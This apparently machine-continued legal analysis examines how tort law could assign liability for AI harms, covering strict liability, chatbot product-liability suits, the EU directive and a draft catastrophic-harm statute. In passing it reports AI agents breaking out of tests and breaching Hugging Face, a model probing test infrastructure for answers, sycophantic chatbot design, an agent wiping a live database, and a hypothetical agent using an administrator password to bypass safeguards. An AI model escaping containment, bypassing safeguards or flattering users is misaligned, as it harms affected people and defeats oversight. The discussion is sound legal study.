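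The parties would mostly argue about whether reasonable care removes the risk. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* ("ultrahazardous" is an older term for "abnormally dangerous"), Porcaro (2026) argues that it does not, because safeguards for a system as complex and unpredictable as advanced AI will always be imperfect. He also mentions a model that tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's test infrastructure while looking for answers to an impossible task.

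But Porcaro also writes that OpenAI ran its July test with few safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office on a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". If that is right, the July breach looks like the leaking tank car, an accident that ordinary care would have prevented. Supporters of the label can answer that models at several developers have broken out, which would be surprising if ordinary care were enough to contain them. That is some evidence, but all of those developers may have been careless. A court would need experts to explain whether models can break out of a properly isolated test.

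This gives the plaintiff a tactical advantage if she pleads both negligence and strict liability, as the railroad did. To avoid the "abnormally dangerous" label, the developer will want to argue that reasonable care prevents breakouts. The plaintiff will then ask why its model broke out. Cyanamid could suggest that someone else had mishandled the car, but OpenAI trained the model and ran the test itself. The developer's best reply is that it took proper care, that the remaining risk is tiny, and that this breach was bad luck. Because the label requires a significant remaining risk, the argument is coherent, but it becomes harder to believe with each new incident.

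The value of testing also favours the developer under the six-factor version, because a developer that never tests for hacking ability will not know how well the model it is about to release can hack. If strict liability covered testing but not release, a company could reduce its exposure by testing less. A court could avoid this by defining the activity as running the model with inadequate isolation, but it would then have to decide what isolation is adequate, which is a negligence question. A cleaner rule would cover running such a model for any purpose, so that a developer gains no advantage by skipping the test.

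Even if a court classifies the activity as abnormally dangerous, the rule may not cover the victim's harm. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to activities that threaten injury and property damage, not data theft and financial loss. The Third Restatement defines physical harm as harm to bodies, land or tangible belongings, which excludes the copying of data. In a 2003 case about unwanted emails to Intel's employees, California's Supreme Court held that electronic messages do not wrongfully interfere with a company's computers unless they damage the computers or impair how they work. Hugging Face could argue that it had to rebuild compromised machines, which is closer to damage than receiving an unwanted email. A claim over the death of a patient after an agent disabled hospital equipment would be much stronger.

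### Releasing a chatbot to the public

Common usage is the biggest obstacle for a plaintiff who wants a court to treat a chatbot as abnormally dangerous. Whether chatbots are in common usage depends on whether judges count the people who supply the technology or the people who use it. In a 1948 case, a Sacramento fumigator filled a basement with cyanide gas to kill cockroaches, and the gas sickened a worker in the pharmacy next door. The fumigator argued that people in his trade used the gas all the time. The California Supreme Court replied that there were few fumigators and that the general public did not use the gas. A plaintiff could likewise argue that only a few companies train and release frontier chatbots.

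The official commentary to the Third Restatement supports the opposite view. It says that supplying electricity to a town is in common usage even if only one company does it, because the wires reach nearly every home. A popular chatbot resembles the electricity supply more than the cyanide. The best explanation for the requirement is fairness, since people who all drive impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits. That explanation fits poorly when someone who has never used a chatbot loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam, but it also fits poorly when a car hits a pedestrian, and driving is still in common usage.

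Henson would drop the factors about common usage and place from the test for AI. The obvious objection is that the common-usage factor keeps strict liability from applying to everyday activities such as driving. She answers that she would apply the rule only to injuries to people, land or personal property from uses of AI that are themselves abnormally dangerous. That narrows the rule but makes it depend even more on the residual-risk factor.

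Her main example, a widely used tool that helps decide which patients get extra medical care, shows how difficult that factor can be. The tool favoured White patients over Black ones, and Henson says it arguably passes the six-factor test. But when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed this kind of bias in 2019, they traced it to the choice to use past spending on a patient as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. They found that a better measure reduced the bias by 84%. Because designers can largely fix this error by choosing a different measure, it is a good case for negligence, and Posner would probably have agreed.

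Henson also argues that AI's unpredictability makes foreseeability, and therefore negligence, hard to prove. That unpredictability supports her argument under the Second Restatement but could weaken it under the Third, which requires a foreseeable risk. Plaintiffs can avoid this problem by describing the risk more broadly. Nobody could predict which company the agents would attack, but a developer that tests for hacking knows that hacking is possible.

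The chatbot's other serious difficulty is that much of the harm comes through somebody else's crime. American judges have gone both ways on criminals and dangerous things:

- In Alaska, thieves broke into a store of explosives and blew it up to hide the theft. The state's supreme court held the company strictly liable in 1978, partly because thieves had broken in before.
- After John Hinckley shot President Reagan in 1981, a wounded police officer sued the gun's manufacturer. The District of Columbia's highest court refused to treat the marketing of handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger came from their use.

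The explosives were still in the company's store, whereas the gunmaker had sold the gun. A chatbot falls between the two, because its developer has put it on the market but still runs the model on its own servers and can refuse a request. This continuing control gives a plaintiff an argument for strict liability. The wording of the Third Restatement is less helpful to her, because it requires that the risk remain even when everyone takes reasonable care, and a fraudster does not. A judge who read it literally would ignore any danger that exists only because of misuse.

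Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* considers misuse alongside the benefits that a developer cannot charge for. A model that helps a criminal write a convincing email also helps millions of honest people write theirs, and a developer that had to pay for every scam might weaken the model for everyone. This is a good argument against making developers pay for every crime in which a chatbot played some part. It is weaker where the developer could easily have blocked the criminal without inconveniencing anyone else, but a negligence claim can also cover that case. Under current law, a plaintiff probably has little chance with this rule, because offering a general-purpose chatbot seems unlikely to count as an abnormally dangerous activity.

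### Publishing a model's weights

Residual risk is easiest to prove for an open-weight model, because the developer loses control of the safeguards once it publishes the weights. If the model can do serious damage when misused, the only reliable precaution is not to publish it. Posner thought strict liability useful in a similar situation, where the way to reduce harm is to do less of the activity rather than to do it more carefully.

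The same loss of control weakens the rest of the claim. Once the weights are public, the developer, like the gunmaker, no longer holds the dangerous thing, and the person who misuses it does so deliberately. Courts seldom call an activity abnormally dangerous in those circumstances. Oddly, a developer whose weights were stolen from a badly guarded server would resemble the Alaskan explosives company and be more exposed to strict liability than one that gave the same weights to everyone. A plaintiff could try to avoid this by defining the activity as the decision to publish, which the developer fully controlled. But the gunmaker also controlled its decision to sell, and that did not persuade the court.

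It is unclear whether open-weight release counts as common usage, because many people run open models but few organisations could train and publish a frontier one. The location factor favours neither side, since a published file soon spreads everywhere. Open-weight models have considerable value to the community, as Hugging Face found when it used one in its own clean-up. A judge would have to weigh many such benefits against a danger that may not have harmed anyone yet. The label "abnormally dangerous" would be easier to defend for a model with a proven and exceptional ability to help make a biological weapon than for open-weight models in general.

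### Whether judges should extend the rule

Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* is due out in 2027, argues that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He accepts that existing doctrine does not mechanically lead to this result, so judges would have to choose to reach it. His argument relies on a gap in negligence law. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a victim may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Judges are also reluctant to hold that building the model at all was careless.

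Ramakrishnan prefers to improve negligence law. He proposes that a victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. Product liability law already has a similar doctrine for malfunctions. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to some economic and emotional harm, which might help Hugging Face more than a strict liability rule limited to physical damage.

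Weil's supporters can reply that this would also require judges to change the law, so it is not obviously more cautious. Even if the case reached a jury, the developer could persuade the jurors that it had been careful, and the victim would then bear the loss. The two proposals would probably produce similar results in a case like the July breach. They differ most when a careful developer's model causes harm, and in cases of misuse, where Ramakrishnan's rule for misbehaving models would often not apply.

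Ramakrishnan also considers how each rule affects the supply of information. In a negligence trial, witnesses have to explain what the developer knew and which precautions it considered. Other developers can learn from the answers, and a careless company may lose its reputation as well as money. Under strict liability, the parties can skip that inquiry. Negligence loses some of this advantage if the developer settles early and confidentially, as defendants often do.

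Ramakrishnan's more troubling point is that tort liability in general can discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers and telling others about them, because they fear being sued. Under negligence, an engineer's memo warning that a test is unsafe may be the plaintiff's best evidence. Strict liability reduces this problem because the plaintiff no longer needs the memo to prove carelessness, though she might still use it to show that the model caused her loss or that the activity was abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or independent experts must check developers before harm occurs. A legislature could also declare some AI development abnormally dangerous by statute, so that judges would not have to weigh the six factors.

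### The November 2026 suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. As its title indicates, their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks an injunction under California's statute against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, not damages under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities.

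That law lets plaintiffs rely on standards from other sources. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, says in a press release that the companies create one by knowingly developing systems that pose catastrophic risk (reported in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

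Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI improve itself recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs want an immediate order that stops each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

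The nonprofits chose California's Unfair Competition Law because they want to prevent an accident, whereas strict liability normally compensates a victim after one. Private plaintiffs under that law cannot recover damages, but they can get an injunction. They must show that they lost money or property, and these groups say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

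The plaintiffs also cite California's law barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but they still have to prove an unlawful or unfair practice. No court had ruled on the case by November 13. California's own suit against OpenAI, filed three days later, also combines claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The six factors could still come up in these cases because, under the Second Restatement, a defendant can be liable for a public nuisance it did not intend if an abnormally dangerous activity caused it. The nonprofits' complaint contains useful evidence for such an argument. They quote a November stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also cite its chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly.

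Defence lawyers would answer that forecasts about future systems do not prove how dangerous today's systems are. A plaintiff seeking damages for a hacked server would also face the mink farmer's problem. Evidence that AI might help someone make a biological weapon would not make its developer strictly liable for the hack, so she would need separate proof that the risk of hacking was serious enough to count as abnormally dangerous.

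## Suing for a defective product

A victim who cannot persuade a judge that AI development is abnormally dangerous may still have a claim in product liability, which requires a product's makers and sellers to pay for harm caused by its defects. American plaintiffs have brought such claims against several chatbot companies, and the European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software.

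Product liability suits different facts from the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. It normally requires the defendant to have supplied the product to someone. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a product claim over that incident would have trouble meeting this requirement. A claim over a chatbot with millions of users would meet it much more easily.

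### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant has to prove that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective, that the defect caused harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. She does not have to be the buyer. Florida, for example, lets bystanders sue if the maker could have foreseen their injuries.

American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked brake pipe in one car.
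- A design defect makes every unit dangerous, because the maker planned it badly.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to warn of a foreseeable risk.

Liability for manufacturing defects is truly strict. A carmaker is liable for a cracked pipe even if its inspections were excellent. People harmed by AI will find this rule hard to use because all copies of a model are normally identical. A plaintiff could argue that a model departs from its intended design when it breaks its developer's published rules. The developer would answer that it shipped the model it meant to and that the rules describe a goal. No court appears to have settled the point.

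Failure-to-warn claims are easier to plead but often fail on causation. Under Florida law, a user cannot sue over the wording of a warning label they never read, or over the lack of a warning about a risk they already knew.

The last requirement, compensable harm, excludes many AI cases. Product liability covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, but American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. A company whose AI accounting software makes an expensive mistake will usually have to rely on its contract.

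### Why design claims resemble negligence

Most claims against AI companies concern design. Many American courts apply a risk-utility test, in which they weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. The claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

Suppose a chatbot keeps talking to a user who has repeatedly mentioned suicide. The claimant's expert proposes that it stop the conversation and direct him to a crisis line. If, to use made-up numbers, the change would cost $1 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm, the existing design is defective. But if the change would also interrupt conversations with novelists and worried parents, at a further cost of $15 million, the developer wins.

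In a negligence case, the jury would ask whether the engineers skipped a precaution worth taking, which is almost the same question. But a product claim focuses on the design, so months of careful testing do not excuse a bad one. A retailer can also be liable for a design it had no part in choosing. Under either rule, a claimant who cannot propose a better design may lose. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, she may have to propose something cruder, such as an age check or fewer permissions.

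The choice of state can decide a case. New York requires the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible. Florida's Supreme Court refused to impose that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), and a claimant there can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows claimants to use either that consumer-expectations test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

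### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

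In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the defendants argued that the chatbot app was a service. They had some precedent, because courts had refused to treat the ideas in violent video games as products. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

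Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She cited an earlier Florida ruling that treated Lyft's app as a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit the plaintiff.

She also let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims continue, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that it knew the technology was dangerous and had supplied computing services tailored to the company's needs.

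At this stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no jury considered either question. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

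Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. The order decided the product question for the design claims, although one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, understates the order by treating the question as still open. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope and that such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

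In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, partly because of a "sycophantic design" that flatters users, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. The request for coordination discussed eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

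### St. Clair v. X.AI

In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued Musk's company xAI. She says users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot Grok turn her photos into sexual images. Her claims include defective design, a manufacturing defect, a marketing defect and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

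Her design claim has an advantage over Garcia's because the safer alternative is obvious. Grok could refuse to undress real people in images, and honest users would lose very little. Damage will be harder to prove. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims by gamblers against the betting company DraftKings on the ground that product liability in that state requires physical injury, according to Mondaq. If other judges follow that ruling, humiliation and lasting distress may not be enough. A negligence claim or a law aimed at deepfakes might suit her better.

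Fortune (2026) reported in late January that the case had moved from state to federal court. The Verge reports that xAI sued her in Texas. No court appears to have decided whether Grok is a product or whether its design was defective.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed on June 1, 2026, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of its ten counts are strict liability claims, one for defective design and one for failure to warn. Four others allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, two allege negligence, and the last two allege fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman, Accusing Company of Prioritizing Profits*.

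Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* lists several of the state's design allegations. Florida says that ChatGPT's free version had no age gate, that its memory feature was on by default, and that parental controls worked only if a family chose to link its accounts. It also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of GPT-4o to a week to beat a Google launch. A rushed evaluation does not prove a design defect, but it would help the state show negligence.

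The complaint also refers to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which is the subject of a separate criminal investigation. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting.

The courts have so far decided only whether the case belongs in state or federal court. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on federal children's privacy rules. A federal judge has since sent it back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida courts have no power over him personally.

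On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. It also wants to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

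Product liability suits are a poor fit for states because a defective product injures residents, not the state itself. When eight more states sued OpenAI in October, they relied on consumer protection and public nuisance laws, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Those laws let a government seek penalties without proving each resident's injury. Product liability is more useful to an injured family.

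Some victims of the Florida State University shooting and their families have brought their own suits. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT was not a product and that the company was not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A decision on whether ChatGPT is a product could matter well beyond Florida.

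### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network from most suits over its users' posts. A chatbot company could argue that its users write the prompts and other people wrote the training data. The obvious reply is that the model generated the answer, and the statute does not protect a company from suits over information it helped create, even in part.

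St. Clair's complaint makes this argument about Grok's images, and three Tennessee teenagers make similar allegations about Grok in a federal suit in California. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thinks the teenagers' suit could test the limits of Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter say an early ruling in *Bouck*, a false-advertising case, suggests that a platform may count as the creator of material its AI tools generate, but they stress that the judge had not yet made any factual findings. Section 230 therefore looks like a weak defence for a chatbot's own words and pictures, although it may still protect a website where users post them.

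The First Amendment may give developers a better defence. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video games and social media without explaining why a model's words are expressive. She drew on a remark by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that a company that leaves decisions to an AI may not be making an expressive choice.

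Developers can fairly reply that readers may value a text regardless of who or what wrote it. Plaintiffs try to avoid this objection by attacking the design instead of the content. In their best recent example, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child. The judge upheld the verdict in June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had caused harm regardless of content. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

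This distinction works well for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. It works less well for flattery, because a "sycophantic" design is visible only in what the chatbot writes. Claims about flattery might therefore fail if higher courts decide that chatbot output is speech, though claims about age checks would probably survive.

### The EU's new directive

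European legislation has largely settled whether software is a product. Under the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), software is a product even if customers reach it only through the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. An open-weight model may therefore fall outside the rules if its publisher earns nothing from it, but a company that builds the model into a paid product can be liable for that product.

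A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a system's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design, although proposing a good one would help her case.

The rules on evidence may help a claimant more than the definition of a product does. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to comply, if the product did not meet safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage, the court also presumes that it caused hers.

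A further presumption is meant for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Critics can object that almost any case about a large model is technically complex, so this presumption could become the normal rule. Supporters can reply that the developer may rebut every presumption and is usually the only party with the records to do so.

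A developer also has a development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. The standard is the state of knowledge in general, so the developer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. How this standard applies to AI models is still uncertain, since researchers know that models can fail but often cannot predict how. Countries may restrict the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive, and the new one allows countries to keep such rules.

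If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue a company that stores or ships the product. Cloud software may have no importer and needs no warehouse, so the representative matters most. The EU's AI Act requires many foreign developers to appoint a representative, who may also be liable under the directive, but no court has ruled on this.

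Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes.

Each country also had to pass its own law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill a year earlier. A claimant should check that her country's law is in force, because she cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. If her country missed the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may have a claim against the state.

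The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside product liability, including most businesses, must therefore use each country's ordinary law.

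### Bills in Congress and New Jersey

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. Victims could sue developers in federal court over unsafe design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A company that deploys a system could be liable too, for example if it altered the system substantially. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Congress has not passed the bill.

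Even if it did, and the bill settled that ChatGPT is a product, design claims could still depend on whether a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer.

New Jersey's A5607 addresses the definition of "product" in one state. The state's Product Liability Act generally protects a manufacturer from a design claim if there was no practical alternative, so a new definition would not be enough for some victims unless the legislature also changed that rule. A state law also cannot override Section 230, though Congress could amend it.

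### An agent that deletes hospital records

Suppose a hospital licenses an AI agent to clear out old files. The agent misreads its instructions and deletes current patient records and their backups. That night, a woman arrives with a stroke. Doctors need to know whether she takes blood thinners before giving her a clot-dissolving drug, and they lose two hours finding out. She is left with a permanently weak arm.

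In the United States, the patient could sue the agent's developer for defective design. Her expert would propose an alternative design in which the agent keeps deleted files for 30 days and asks a person to approve large deletions. Ordinary software has offered such features for decades, so the alternative is cheap and plainly feasible. A neurologist would also have to testify that earlier treatment would probably have saved the use of her arm. The developer would blame the hospital for giving the agent access to the backups, and the jury might divide responsibility between them. Section 230 and the First Amendment would give the developer little protection, because deleting a file is not publishing someone else's information and does not look much like speech.

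Her case becomes much harder if the agent already had both safeguards but found an administrator's password and used it to get around them. She would then need to identify an alternative design that would have prevented the bypass. The developer may argue that nobody knows of one that would leave the agent useful.

Now suppose the hospital is in Munich, the developer is American, and the product came onto the market after the new rules took effect. The patient could ask the court to order disclosure of the agent's logs. Deleting current records during a routine clear-out is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect even if she could not explain how the agent got past its safeguards. She could also argue that lost records typically delay treatment, though calling the neurologist as well would be safer. The development-risk defence would probably fail, because developers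 already know that agents can delete the wrong data. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent wiped a user's live database.

If a German company had built the agent on the American developer's model, that company would be the manufacturer. The developer could also be liable if the model was a defective component, in which case the patient could collect her whole loss from either company. She might prefer to sue the German company because she could enforce a judgment against it at home.

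The hospital is in a weaker position than its patient in both countries. In the United States, it would probably have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of restoring the records. In Germany, it could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, because it is not an individual and the data were used for professional purposes. It would have to sue under its contract or prove fault, without the help the AI Liability Directive might have given it. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, so the hospital should negotiate that clause before giving the agent access to its backups.

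## Writing a strict liability statute for frontier AI

A legislature can impose strict liability for AI harms by statute, as Congress did for oil spills, without waiting for judges to decide whether AI development is abnormally dangerous or whether a chatbot is a product. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a seven-page draft of such a statute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 for any American state to adopt.

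Section 5 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, and makes frontier developers strictly liable for the "catastrophic harm" such a model causes. Victims do not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that its model acted autonomously. Several clauses, however, would give defence lawyers ample room for argument.

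### How much harm is enough

The Act applies only if a model causes one of these results:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The threshold keeps everyday claims out of the Act, which helps supporters answer the objection that strict liability would drive useful products off the market. But it also makes liability jump suddenly. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death and the developer took every reasonable precaution. The developer would owe nothing under the Act for 99 deaths but $1 billion for 100, because the last death makes it strictly liable for all the others. A trial could depend on whether the accident or something else killed one elderly patient.

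The Act preserves ordinary claims for negligence and product liability, so the families of 99 victims could still bring them. But one of the main arguments in the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims cannot see the safety decisions made inside a developer's labs, and a single victim has the same difficulty.

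A possible solution comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), which recommended a presumption of negligence for systems that fall short of the strict liability threshold but pass a lower capability threshold. A legislature could apply the same approach to the amount of harm. Below 100 deaths, the developer would have to pay unless it proved it had taken reasonable care, as airlines must for their largest claims under the Montreal Convention.

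Deaths and injuries count whether they happen in one event or build up over 12 months across one developer's models. If 100 people died in a year after separate conversations with a company's chatbots, the Act would apply. A widow would have to prove 99 other deaths as well as her husband's, probably without access to the medical records. Critics can also argue that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might cause more than 100 deaths a year while saving many more lives, which the Act does not take into account.

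The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly not qualify. Nobody was hurt and the known losses are far below $1 billion, so the company would have to argue that it is critical infrastructure. The Act borrows the federal definition, which covers systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. The Act also adds any "model or asset" that is similarly important to the state. "Model" appears to be a mistake for "system". Many AI companies rely on Hugging Face, but the intruder reached only some internal datasets and credentials.

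OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Act designates the "development, training, and release" of a model as abnormally dangerous, so even if the agents had shut down a power grid, OpenAI could have argued that the designation does not cover a model it never released. Changing "and" to "or" would remove this argument.

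### Who counts as a frontier developer

A company is a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about four months to reach that threshold. The number is in square brackets so that each legislature can choose its own.

The bill applies its threshold of 10^26 training operations to the developer, although the institute's summary applies it to each model. A company that has passed the threshold once is therefore responsible for every sufficiently dangerous model it controls, including one trained with a tenth of that computing. A rival that has never gone above 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, even if its model is just as dangerous.

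To count as a frontier model, a model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thinking and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. Nobody can be sure that a model meets the second condition until it causes a catastrophe. A compute threshold is cruder, but a company and its insurer can check it before training starts.

A legislature could add a cost test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that would limit liability, covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. As chips get cheaper, more companies will exceed the compute threshold, while a model will have to be larger to exceed the cost threshold. Neither test covers a small company that finds a much more efficient way to build a dangerous model. To cover such a company, the legislature would need a capability test or a regulator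 that can add models to a list.

The bill also uses the undefined term "high-capability AI model" in several places, including the open-weight rule and the exemption for deployers. The term is probably left over from an earlier draft. Courts usually assume that different words mean different things, so a developer sued over published weights would argue that "high-capability" is harder to meet than "frontier". The drafter should use "frontier AI model" throughout.

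### Liability along the chain of development

When several frontier developers contribute to the same model, the Act makes them jointly and severally liable. Suppose one company trains a base model, a second trains it further to act as an agent, and the agent causes $2 billion of damage. The victims can collect the full amount from the first company. If a court finds the second company 70% responsible, the first can recover $1.4 billion from it, provided the second has the money.

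This works less well if the second company is a startup that has never used close to 10^26 operations. The startup is then outside the chain, so the base model's developer pays the whole $2 billion even if the startup removed the safeguards. The developer would have to rely on some other law to recover anything from the startup.

The Act exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, toolmakers, universities and ordinary users, unless they share management with a frontier developer. Exempt parties remain liable under other laws, so a hospital that carelessly gave an agent control of its ventilators could still face a negligence claim. The institute's reason is that smaller companies can do little to test or repair someone else's model. But deployers can decide what the model has access to, and the exemption weakens their incentive to decide carefully.

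The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, authorises joint and several liability across the whole AI value chain. That would give victims more defendants to collect from, but a small business might have to pay for a disaster it could not have prevented. A legislature could instead exempt deployers unless they disabled safeguards or ignored the developer's written limits. A proposal in Lawfare would widen liability by making all frontier companies jointly cover catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay.

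The Act does not list any defences. If a saboteur or a foreign army caused the disaster, a court would have to decide whether the usual common law defences apply. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework, by contrast, says developers should not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools, according to The Fulcrum. Even a legislature that sides with the institute should replace the words "caused by" a model, because a developer could argue that a terrorist, not its model, caused the deaths from a biological weapon. The Illinois bill avoids this argument by using "caused or materially enabled by", and a strict liability statute could borrow the phrase.

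### Five years for open weights

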